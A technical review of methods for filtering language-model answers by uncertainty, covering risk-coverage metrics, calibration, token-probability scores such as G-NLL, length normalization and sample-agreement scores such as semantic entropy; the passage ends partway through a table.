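# Filtering Language Model Outputs by Uncertainty: Comparing Selective-Prediction Methods on Synthetic and Real Tasks

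## What filtering by uncertainty is and how a filter is measured

Selective prediction means letting a predictive system answer some inputs and abstain on the rest. It matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they write false statements as fluently as true ones, a failure researchers call hallucination. The simplest way to make a language model selective is to filter its answers using a confidence score and a threshold. The score should be higher for answers that are more likely to be correct. If it reaches the threshold, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the user sees "I don't know", or a person takes over the question. Many papers instead use an uncertainty score, which is a confidence score with its sign reversed.

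A filter chooses which of the model's answers to keep, without changing them. It reduces errors by returning fewer answers, and how many it must withhold to reach a given error rate depends on how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### From token probabilities to a released answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and what it has written so far. A decoding procedure then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. The model adds the token to the text and repeats these steps until it produces a special token that marks the end.

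The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its chosen tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has probability 0.68. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes this product as a common measure of uncertainty, and the usual filter as a single cutoff on it.

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability that the model writes those exact words. Filtering requires the probability that the answer is correct, which decoding does not provide. Substitutes include token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, the model's own assessment of its answer, and the output of a classifier trained to predict errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for a question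 paired with a particular answer from scores for the question alone. A question-level score can help decide whether to answer, but it cannot help choose between two candidate answers to the same question.

### The answer-or-abstain rule

How sure should the system be before it answers? That depends on what an error costs. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule with one parameter τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, an error costs τ, and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

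p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

Abstaining scores 0, so the system should answer when p > τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85, so one error cancels the gain from more than five correct answers. At τ = 0, an error scores the same as a blank, so the system should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Many benchmarks grade language models this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that benchmarks instead state a confidence target in the prompt, so that a model has a definite level of certainty to meet before answering.

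The rule is much older than language models. Chi-Keung Chow studied character recognition with a reject option in 1957, and in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and reject rates. Chow's version assigns one penalty to errors and another to rejections, and the system abstains when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting. With a penalty of 1 for an error and 1 − τ for a rejection, the system again answers when p > τ. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and made the trade-off between risk and coverage central to the subject. They also showed that, on some data, a linear classifier can guarantee zero errors only by abstaining on everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in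 *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to deep networks by adding a threshold on a score from an already trained classifier's output.

It is often hard to say how much worse an error is than a withheld answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that may hand control back to the driver, where someone would have to decide how many unnecessary handovers are as bad as one crash. An operator may find it easier to set a tolerable error rate and get as many answers as possible within it, or to set the share of questions that must be answered and get as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these two goals and Chow's, which requires weighing errors against withheld answers, lead to the same kind of strategy and differ only in the cutoff. The system releases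 answers whose probability of error is below the cutoff and withholds those above it. It may need to choose at random for answers exactly at the cutoff.

The score therefore works even if it isn't a probability, as long as it puts the inputs in the same order as their true error probabilities and someone finds the right cutoff. For this reason, most of the measures below test only the order.

### Coverage and selective risk on ten answers

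Coverage is the fraction of inputs the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it releases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and, if the score predicts correctness well, also raises selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

The table uses an example of ten answers, six correct and four wrong, sorted from the highest confidence score to the lowest. Their order is correct, correct, correct, wrong, correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong, wrong. In each successive row, the filter lets one more answer through.

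| Coverage | Answer just added | Errors among released answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 20% | right | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 30% | right | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 50% | right | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 60% | right | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 70% | wrong | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| 80% | right | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 90% | wrong | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| 100% | wrong | 4 of 10 | 40% |

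At half coverage the risk is 20%, half the risk with no filter. The curve is jagged because it is based on only ten answers, and between 40% and 60% coverage the risk even falls as the system answers more. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots a curve for 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a standard image-recognition test. That curve rises steadily, from a risk of about 6% at half coverage to 29% at full coverage.

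The table also shows how the best threshold changes with the penalty for an error. The average score per question under the rule above equals coverage × (1 − risk − τ), an identity that Terven and colleagues use. At τ = 0.6, releasing six answers gives the best average score, 0.14, while releasing all ten scores 0. At τ = 0.8, releasing three answers is best, with a score of 0.06, while releasing six scores only 0.02. Finding these optima requires knowing the labels, so an operator who must fix the threshold beforehand will usually do somewhat worse.

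### Single-number summaries of a curve

Whole curves are awkward to compare, so papers mostly report one number for each method. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence score than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. If ten answers are ranked by confidence and the correct ones are in places 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, there are 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answers in places 1, 2 and 3 rank above all four incorrect ones, those in places 5 and 6 rank above three each, and the one in place 8 ranks above two. This puts 20 of the 24 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

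AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. Geifman and colleagues compute it as the plain average of the selective risks at all the cutoffs, so for the ten answers it is the average of the last column, 0.189. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random.

An AURC of 0.189 is hard to interpret alone, because the model's accuracy limits how low AURC can go. A perfect ranking would put the six correct answers first. Its risk would stay at zero up to 60% coverage and then rise through 1/7, 2/8 and 3/9 to 4/10, for an AURC of 0.113. The difference between 0.189 and 0.113 is 0.076. This is the excess AURC, which Geifman and colleagues proposed as a fairer basis for comparison across problems. For large test sets, they approximate the perfect value by r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the overall error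 rate. The approximation was off by only 0.00002 on the CIFAR-100 set, but on these ten answers it would give 0.094 instead of 0.113.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) puts the same comparison on a scale from 0 for random rejection to 1 for perfect rejection. Rejecting answers at random leaves the risk at the overall error rate at every level of coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes for its own baseline, so a random filter on the ten answers has an AURC of 0.4. The actual score improves on that by 0.4 − 0.189 = 0.211, and a perfect score would improve on it by 0.4 − 0.113 = 0.287. The PRR is the first improvement divided by the second, or about 0.74. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compute PRR this way, using the average quality of the retained answers over all rejection rates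 from 0 to 1.

Other papers use the name PRR for different quantities. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), Malinin and Gales assume that a human expert replaces each rejected output with a correct one, and they measure the error rate over the whole set, including the replacements. This version gives 0.67 on the ten answers. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) still measures the quality of the retained outputs but stops once half of all outputs have been rejected, on the grounds that rejecting more is impractical. This version gives about 0.6 on the same ten answers. Comparing PRRs from different papers therefore requires checking which version each paper used.

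### Where the summaries disagree

If one score beats another at every coverage, it also does better on both AUROC and AURC. Ding, Liu and colleagues proved in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) that, for two models of equal accuracy, one dominates the other in the ROC plot exactly when it dominates in the risk-coverage plot. The two measures can disagree only when the curves cross. For example, the four errors could be in places 3, 8, 9 and 10, or in places 6, 7, 8 and 9. Both rankings have 20 of 24 pairs in order, so both have an AUROC of 0.83. But the early error at place 3 raises the first ranking's AURC to 0.208, compared with 0.167 for the second. At half coverage the first ranking has a risk of 20% and the second has none. At 70% coverage the first has the lower risk, 14% against 29%, so the better filter depends on the coverage the operator plans to use.

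AURC gives the most weight to errors near the top of the list. An error in place 4 raises the selective risk at that cutoff and every later one, and its effect is largest at the early cutoffs, where there are fewer other answers to dilute it. In the original ten-answer example, the error in place 4 contributes 0.110 of the total AURC of 0.189, while the error in last place contributes 0.010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a defect. They show a case on CIFAR-10, a simpler image test, where the method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking gets the better AURC, because the other method made a few of its 446 errors with very high confidence. The images behind those few errors turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A few bad labels can therefore decide a comparison, which is a concern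 for any task where the grader makes mistakes.

Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of released errors by all inputs instead of by the released answers, and then averages over coverage. For right-or-wrong grading it depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

The ten answers have an AUGRC of 0.12. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets. Like AUGRC, Malinin and Gales's curve counts errors over the whole set. When answers are graded right or wrong, their ratio, PRR, therefore equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which gives the 0.67 above and adds no information to AUROC.

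Whether AURC's extra weight on errors among the most confident answers is a flaw depends on the use. Someone who will release only the most confident tenth of the answers has good reason to care most about those errors, though the risk at 10% coverage would be more useful to them than any average. For ranking methods in general, the objection by Traub and colleagues seems right. They also point out that excess AURC, which subtracts the perfect AURC to remove the influence of the model's accuracy, does not remove it.

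### Ranking is not calibration

A score is calibrated when its values match the observed frequency of correct answers, so 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Lee and colleagues define perfect calibration as P(correct | score = t) = t for every t between 0 and 1. A score can be calibrated without ranking answers well, or the reverse.

Suppose a score gives 0.99 to each of the six correct answers and 0.98 to each of the four wrong ones. It ranks the answers perfectly, and a threshold of 0.985 releases every correct answer and no errors. But it is poorly calibrated, since answers with a score of 0.98 are never correct. An operator who treated the scores as probabilities and applied the rule p > τ with τ = 0.9 would release all ten answers, with a risk of 40%. Now suppose another score gives 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, because six of the ten answers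 are correct. But every pair of answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can do better than chance.

Some popular measures combine the two properties. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The perfect ranker gets 0.38, while the constant score gets a better 0.24 despite being useless as a filter. Terven and colleagues therefore report AUROC alongside the Brier score and warn that a better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration.

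Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. A standard method uses answers whose correctness is known to fit a rising S-shaped curve that maps raw scores to probabilities. Because the curve is rising, the answers stay in the same order and AUROC does not change. Rescaling cannot fix poor ranking, because it cannot separate two answers that have the same score. Geifman and colleagues therefore treat ranking as the core task and leave calibration to existing methods. Calibration still matters to anyone who wants to set the threshold directly from τ or show the score to a user.

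### Ignorance and ambiguity

A model's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to work in a language with little training text. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, as when a phrase is ambiguous or several responses are equally valid, and more training can't remove it.

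Total uncertainty can be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts in two ways. The first uses error rates. The aleatoric part is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor could reach with the information it is given, and the epistemic part is any further error a particular model adds. The second uses entropy, which measures in bits how widely a probability distribution spreads. It considers many versions of the model, all equally compatible with the training data. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the versions' individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the disagreement between versions. These two parts add up to the entropy of the averaged prediction.

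A coin toss and an obscure treaty show the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Asked about the next toss of a fair coin, every version of the model gives heads 50%. That is one bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric. Asked whether the treaty dates from an odd or an even year, half of the versions give odd 100% and half give even 100%. The average is again 50%, so there is still one bit of uncertainty, but all of it is epistemic. The rule p > τ treats the two questions alike, and at τ = 0.85 the system should abstain on both. A history book would resolve the uncertainty about the treaty but not about the coin. Nobody has all the versions in practice, so researchers approximate them with a few separately trained networks, or by randomly switching off parts of a single one.

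The distinction matters for filtering because spread can differ from risk of error. A model asked to name a river in France may divide its probability among the Loire, the Rhône and the Seine. All three are correct, but a filter that treats spread as a warning would withhold them. In the opposite and worse case, a model that has learned a falsehood can put nearly all its probability on one wrong answer and repeat it in every sample. Terven and colleagues note that such consistent errors can escape detection methods based on agreement.

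### Comparing filters at matched coverage

Common statistics can mislead when two systems abstain at different rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. Model A answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while model B answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. A has the lower hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions), at 0.05% compared with 8%, but B has the higher overall accuracy, at 72% compared with 4.95%. Neither figure shows which model abstains better, because B might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

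Any single score over all questions has to assign some value to an abstention. Overall accuracy counts it as an error, the hallucination rate counts it as a success, and accuracy minus hallucination rate puts it halfway between. A system can therefore improve its score just by abstaining more or less often. For example, withholding five of the ten answers at random lowers the expected hallucination rate from 40% to 20%, while the expected selective risk stays at 40%.

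Stating the penalty for an error openly is more honest, but it doesn't show whether A's or B's confidence is the better guide to correctness. Under the scoring rule above, B scores higher than A when τ is below about 0.89 and lower when τ is above it. This comparison is useful to someone who must deploy one of the two unchanged.

To compare two filters, Zhang and colleagues hold coverage fixed. They adjust one filter's threshold until both filters answer the same fraction of questions, then compare selective risk. This works even when the other filter is a model trained to abstain by itself, which typically has only one coverage and no threshold to adjust. Selective risk can differ greatly between filters at the same coverage. On ImageNet, a big image-recognition test, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's highest output probability with a score that measures how much the output varies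 when parts of the network are switched off at random. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the output probability and more than 20% with the more elaborate score.

A score with only a few distinct values, such as the share of five samples that agree, produces many ties, so there may be no threshold that gives the coverage a comparison needs. Releasing a random subset of the tied answers achieves that coverage, as in the optimal strategies of Franc and colleagues.

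To tell which of two scores is better, both have to filter the same answers, because risk at matched coverage also depends on how accurate the model is. A random filter on a model that is right 90% of the time has an expected risk of 10% at half coverage. The ten-answer ranking had a risk of 20% at the same coverage, even though its score sorts answers far better than chance, because its model is right only 60% of the time.

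## Likelihood thresholds: scoring an answer by its token probabilities

A likelihood threshold releases an answer when the model gave its tokens high enough probability. This filter takes the least computation to run because the model already computes those probabilities as it writes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes these scores as the earliest and most studied, and as the usual baselines for newer ones.

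The idea comes from classifiers, which give a probability to every label on a fixed list. In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the highest of those probabilities as a confidence score. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, tested whether more elaborate scores beat it. They used BERT-base, a small language model, on 17 datasets covering question answering, duplicate detection and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The alternatives included averaging over runs with parts of the network switched off at random, and training a second model to predict errors. None was consistently better than the highest probability. Most did slightly better on data like the training data, almost no better on data from other sources, and worse on adversarial data.

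BERT only had to pick a label or mark a span in a given passage. A model that writes free text chooses every token, so the filter has to combine many probabilities into one score.

### Scores that need only one output

Let T be the number of tokens in the answer, pₜ the probability of the t-th token, and p(v) the probability of any token v in the vocabulary at the same step. The table applies each score to the three-token answer from the previous section, whose token probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Logarithms are natural.

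| Score | Formula | Example | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | 0.684 | Chosen tokens |
| Mean log-probability | (1/T) Σ log pₜ | −0.127 | Chosen tokens |
| Perplexity | exp(−mean log-probability) | 1.135 | Chosen tokens |
| Minimum token probability | min pₜ | 0.80 | Chosen tokens |
| Mean token entropy | (1/T) Σ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v) | Depends on the other tokens | Whole vocabulary |
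| G-NLL | −Σ log max p(v) | 0.380, if the answer is greedy | Chosen tokens of the greedy answer |

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) proposed the last score, G-NLL, which is the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer. If the system releases greedy answers, G-NLL ranks them in the reverse order of sequence probability. Perplexity also reverses the order of mean log-probability. The six scores therefore give only four different filters.

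Mean token entropy averages how spread out the token probabilities are at each step, regardless of which token is picked. If a step has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats whichever one is sampled, so it doesn't indicate when the unlikely token was chosen.

These scores require no extra generation, except that a system that samples its answers needs a separate greedy run for G-NLL. If only the text of an answer was saved, anyone with the model's weights can get the probability of each token by running the question and answer through the model once. Agnimo and colleagues used this technique, called teacher forcing, to score responses that human annotators had already checked.

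### Which commercial interfaces return the probabilities

Someone who runs an open-weight model can compute every score in the table. Customers of a commercial model depend on the provider to return token log-probabilities ("logprobs"), which are unavailable for several recent models.

Google introduced log probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Developers later got an error message when they requested them from the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, although the request had worked until that day, according to the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Reports about the older Gemini 2.5 conflict.

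OpenAI's interface rejects requests for logprobs from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A user quotes the error message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got logprobs from both models by switching reasoning off, but lost them when asking for output in a fixed data format. Access depends on the exact model and settings and can end suddenly, so it is worth sending a test request before designing a filter that relies on logprobs.

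When a model reasons before answering, the probabilities of its answer tokens indicate little about whether the answer is right. If its working ends in 42, the model will almost certainly write 42 as its answer, even if the working is wrong. A likelihood score would therefore have to cover the working as well.

### When to correct for length

If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.73 and an eight-token answer has 0.43. A threshold of 0.5 therefore releases the short answer and withholds the long one, even though every token has the same probability. Length normalization replaces the product of the token probabilities with its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean, which is 0.9 for both answers. Thresholds on mean log-probability and perplexity make the same correction on different scales.

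Whether to normalize for length depends on whether the extra tokens add chances of error. If the answer is an eight-digit number and each digit has a 90% chance of being right given the digits before it, the product correctly gives the whole number a 43% chance. Normalization would hide the eight chances of error. But if five of the eight tokens just repeat the question, they add no risk of error, and the product penalizes the answer for being a full sentence.

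Averaging can also hide a single low-probability token. Suppose an answer has twenty tokens at 0.99 and one, the crucial name, at 0.3. Its geometric mean is 0.94, higher than that of the answers above. Its sequence probability (0.25) and minimum token probability (0.3) are both low enough to flag it.

In real tasks, the link between length and uncertainty can be a bias or can reflect real differences in quality. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how scores and answer quality change with length. In translation, quality hardly depended on length, because the length of the source sentence largely determines the length of the output. Uncertainty based on sequence probability still rose with length, which is a bias. Perplexity and mean token entropy fell with length, so dividing by length had overcorrected. In school maths problems, longer solutions were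 wrong more often, so length did help predict errors.

*TokUR* (2025) found the same on three sets of maths problems. Normalizing the log-likelihood consistently lowered its AUROC, and a score that ignored the probabilities and ranked shorter solutions higher was competitive. A common rule of thumb, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends for its own score, is to use raw probabilities for short answers and normalized ones for long answers. These results fit that rule poorly, because maths solutions are long and the raw sum ranks them better.

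Vashurin and colleagues offer a less blunt correction. Without using labels, they fit a line, α × length + β, that predicts the uncertainty score from an answer's length, then subtract the prediction from the score. The remainder shows whether an answer is more uncertain than others of its length. Where quality depends on length, they fit a second line to graded answers and add that part of the trend back.

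In translation, the correction raised the prediction-rejection ratio of sequence probability by an average of 0.09 when outputs were graded with COMET, an automatic quality measure. On the maths problems, it did not improve the ratio for sequence probability but raised the ratio for perplexity by 0.09. This fits the explanation above, since sequence probability already penalises longer answers, which is the right direction for maths, while perplexity removes that penalty.

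Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that answer length can also make the raw product of token probabilities look better in a test than it is, because some automatic graders, like the raw product, favour short answers.

### Confidence in the wording and in the content

Even with length held fixed, an answer can have a low probability because the model divided probability among several different facts, or among several wordings of the same fact. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, give the example of a question about what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. A good answer might repeat the date and mention that Buzz Aldrin was there too. Each addition lowers the sequence probability but has little to do with whether the answer is right.

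Splitting probability among phrasings of the same answer can also favour a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a model gives probability 0.4 to "Sydney" and 0.2 each to "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Canberra has 0.6 of the probability in total, but "Sydney" has twice the sequence probability of any correct string.

Some methods correct the score by taking a weighted average of the tokens' log-probabilities. TokenSAR, a method from 2023, deletes one token at a time and gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning more. Lin and colleagues object that deleting pieces of words leaves non-words, and that the method ignores the question. They instead ask the model whether its answer is correct, disregard the verdict, and weight each token of the answer by how much attention the model pays to it while judging. Attention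 here means the internal weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. The models they used compute over a thousand sets of these weights in parallel, and they keep the ten that best predict correctness on 1,000 labelled questions. In both methods the token weights add up to one, so the score is still an average and does not penalize length.

### Claim-conditioned probability, step by step

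A more direct fix is to change the probabilities themselves. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) proposes claim-conditioned probability for long texts that mix true and false statements. The paper distinguishes uncertainty about what kind of fact to state next, about which words to use, and about the fact itself, and only the last should count against a claim.

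The method first splits the text into short factual claims, a job Fadeeva and colleagues gave to GPT-4, and matches each claim to its words in the original. For every word it takes the ten most probable alternatives at that position. A small language-inference model then compares the claim up to that word with a version that has the alternative in its place. If the new version entails the original, the two mean the same. If it contradicts the original, the alternative states a different fact of the same kind. If it does neither, the alternative would have started some other kind of claim, and the method drops it. The score for the word is

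(probability of alternatives with the same meaning) ÷ (probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning),

where the word itself counts as having the same meaning.

Suppose a biography reads "He studied film", and after "He studied" the model gave 0.30 to "film", 0.20 to "cinema", 0.10 to "law", 0.25 to "in" and 0.15 to "at". The token probability of 0.30 suggests doubt about the claim, but only "law" contradicts it. "Cinema" is a synonym, so its probability is added to that of "film". "In" and "at" would have led to a place or a date, so the calculation leaves them out. The word "film" therefore scores (0.30 + 0.20) ÷ (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.83. Function words such as "the" automatically score 1, and the claim's confidence score is the product of its word scores.

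Fadeeva and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability on biographies of famous people. For four models writing in English, with labels from an automatic fact-checker, its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain product. On 100 claims that people had checked, the figures were 0.78 and 0.67. The gain nearly disappeared for GPT-4 writing in Arabic, at 0.56 compared with 0.55. Claim-conditioned probability therefore helps, but it is still a weak filter at an AUROC of 0.66, its value for two of the four English models.

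Scoring added 8% to the running time, or 3% with a smaller inference model, not counting the time to split the text into claims. The method needs the model's alternatives to each word as well as the word it chose. Reducing the alternatives from ten to five lowered AUROC by 0.02, and OpenAI's interface supplied only five at the time. The method also compares word by word, so it cannot recognize when two answers state the same fact in differently structured sentences.

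### The theoretical case for G-NLL

Aichberger and colleagues instead defend the unadjusted product of token probabilities. They start from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probability distribution once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if stating the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty. Averaging any proper rule's penalty over a model's own possible answers gives a measure of uncertainty.

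With the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −log p(y) for an outcome y, and the average is the entropy of the model's answers. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible answer, so in practice people estimate it from a handful of samples. The zero-one rule has a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the model's most probable answer, y\*, and 1 otherwise. Its average is

1 − p(y\*),

which depends on a single answer. Taking −log p(y\*) instead keeps the same order and avoids tiny numbers. Greedy decoding then stands in for the search for y\*, and the result is G-NLL. The argument supports the sum of log-probabilities and gives no support to dividing by length.

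In the derivation, 1 − p(y\*) is the chance that a new sample would differ from the most probable answer, y\*. This equals the chance of an error if the correct answer is a single exact string and the model's probabilities match how often each string is correct. Both conditions can fail. On the question about Australia's capital, y\* is "Sydney", and its score does not reflect that three other strings all name Canberra. Aichberger and colleagues define a version that uses the most probable meaning instead, but leave it to later work. That version needs several samples, so it loses the method's main advantage.

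The full derivation also includes a term for epistemic uncertainty. It is too hard to estimate for a network with billions of parameters, so Aichberger and colleagues drop it, as most work on the subject does. A falsehood that the model has learned firmly therefore gets a G-NLL near zero.

Greedy decoding is less of a worry. It can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding then finds an answer with probability 0.30 and misses one with 0.36. Aichberger and colleagues tested this on 2,000 artificial distributions over four-token sequences, small enough to list every possibility. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates varied widely even with multiple samples. The test was fairly easy, since two of the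 twenty tokens held about 85% of the probability at each step on average. On real trivia questions, a wider search improved AUROC only slightly. If the system releases the greedy answer, G-NLL is exactly that answer's negative log-probability, even if a more probable answer exists.

Aichberger and colleagues tested how well G-NLL ranks real answers by comparing it with five entropy measures, each using ten samples, on trivia, web-search questions and elementary maths. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, against 0.707 for the best of the five, and came first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and grader. It lost all three comparisons on the 70-billion-parameter model with instruction training, which is the closest of the six models to a deployed assistant. On full-sentence answers it won three comparisons and lost three, as one would expect of a score that depends on how an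 answer is worded.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) later compared a broader set of 14 scores in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Three of the four researchers had also proposed G-NLL. When they averaged over several language-model graders, G-NLL was among the top three scores 38% of the time, and perplexity and minimum token probability 13% of the time each. Answer length, which uses no probabilities, was in the top three 31% of the time. When they instead picked the most favourable grader for each score, the shares rose to 69% for G-NLL, 44% for perplexity and 50% for minimum token probability. Tests of a likelihood threshold should therefore include length alone as a baseline, to see how much the probabilities add.

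## Self-consistency and semantic entropy: scoring an answer by agreement among samples

A likelihood threshold scores one string of tokens, so it misses any probability the model gives to other wordings of the same answer. A filter can instead sample several answers to the same question and count different wordings of one answer together. This needs only the text of the samples, so it also works with commercial models that return no token probabilities. It takes more compute, because the model has to answer every question many times.

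Sampling also suits models that write out their working before they answer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* that the probability of an extracted answer is a sum over every output that leads to it, which has too many terms to compute. The fraction of samples that end in that answer estimates the sum, so ten samples that reach 42 through different workings all count toward 42.

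All these filters assume that answers the model repeats are more often correct. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and database query writing, and found that it held widely. It fails when the model has learned a falsehood and repeats it, though a trained probe can sometimes catch these errors.

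### From samples to a decision

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample K answers to the same question at a fixed temperature.
2. Extract the final answer from each sample, or group the samples that mean the same.
3. Compute a score from the groups.
4. Release an answer if the score passes the threshold.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 cuts the second token's chance to about 1%. Lower temperatures therefore produce more agreement on almost every question, whether or not the answers are correct, so a threshold chosen at one temperature doesn't carry over to another. Cole and colleagues drew ten samples at a temperature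 of 0.5, while Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten at 1.

The released answer need not be one of the samples. Cole and colleagues release the greedy answer and score it by the share of samples that match it. Other systems use self-consistency, which selects the most frequent answer, and take that answer's share of the samples as its confidence score. Researchers first used self-consistency to improve accuracy by majority vote.

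### Four sets of ten samples

Suppose we sample ten answers to the previous section's question about Australia's capital. "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" come up twice each, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. "Sydney" is the most common exact string, but grouping the answers by meaning gives groups of 6, 3 and 1, so Canberra wins with a majority share of 0.6.

Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the groups. If n_c of the K samples fall in group c, the discrete version is

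−Σ (n_c/K) ln(n_c/K).

For groups of 6, 3 and 1, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, compared with 1.56 if every wording counts as a separate answer. It is zero when all K samples agree and reaches its maximum, ln K, when no two agree. That maximum is 1.61 for five samples and 2.30 for ten, so a threshold also depends on K.

The probability-weighted version uses token probabilities instead of counts. It sums the probabilities of the samples in each group, rescales the totals to sum to one, and takes the entropy of the result. Farquhar and colleagues first normalize each sample's probability for length, which they say has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. They found that the discrete version, which doesn't need token probabilities, performed about as well.

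Graph-based scores avoid sorting the samples into hard groups. They treat the samples as points in a network and give each pair a similarity s between 0 and 1. A sample's degree is the sum of its similarities to all the samples, itself included. The degree-matrix score averages 1 − s over all K² pairs, so it rises as the samples become less similar. If s can only be 0 or 1, the score equals 1 − Σ(n_c/K)², the chance that two samples picked at random (with replacement) disagree. With graded similarities, a full date and the matching year can count as nearly the same answer.

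| Group sizes | Majority share | Discrete semantic entropy | Degree-matrix score (s = 0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
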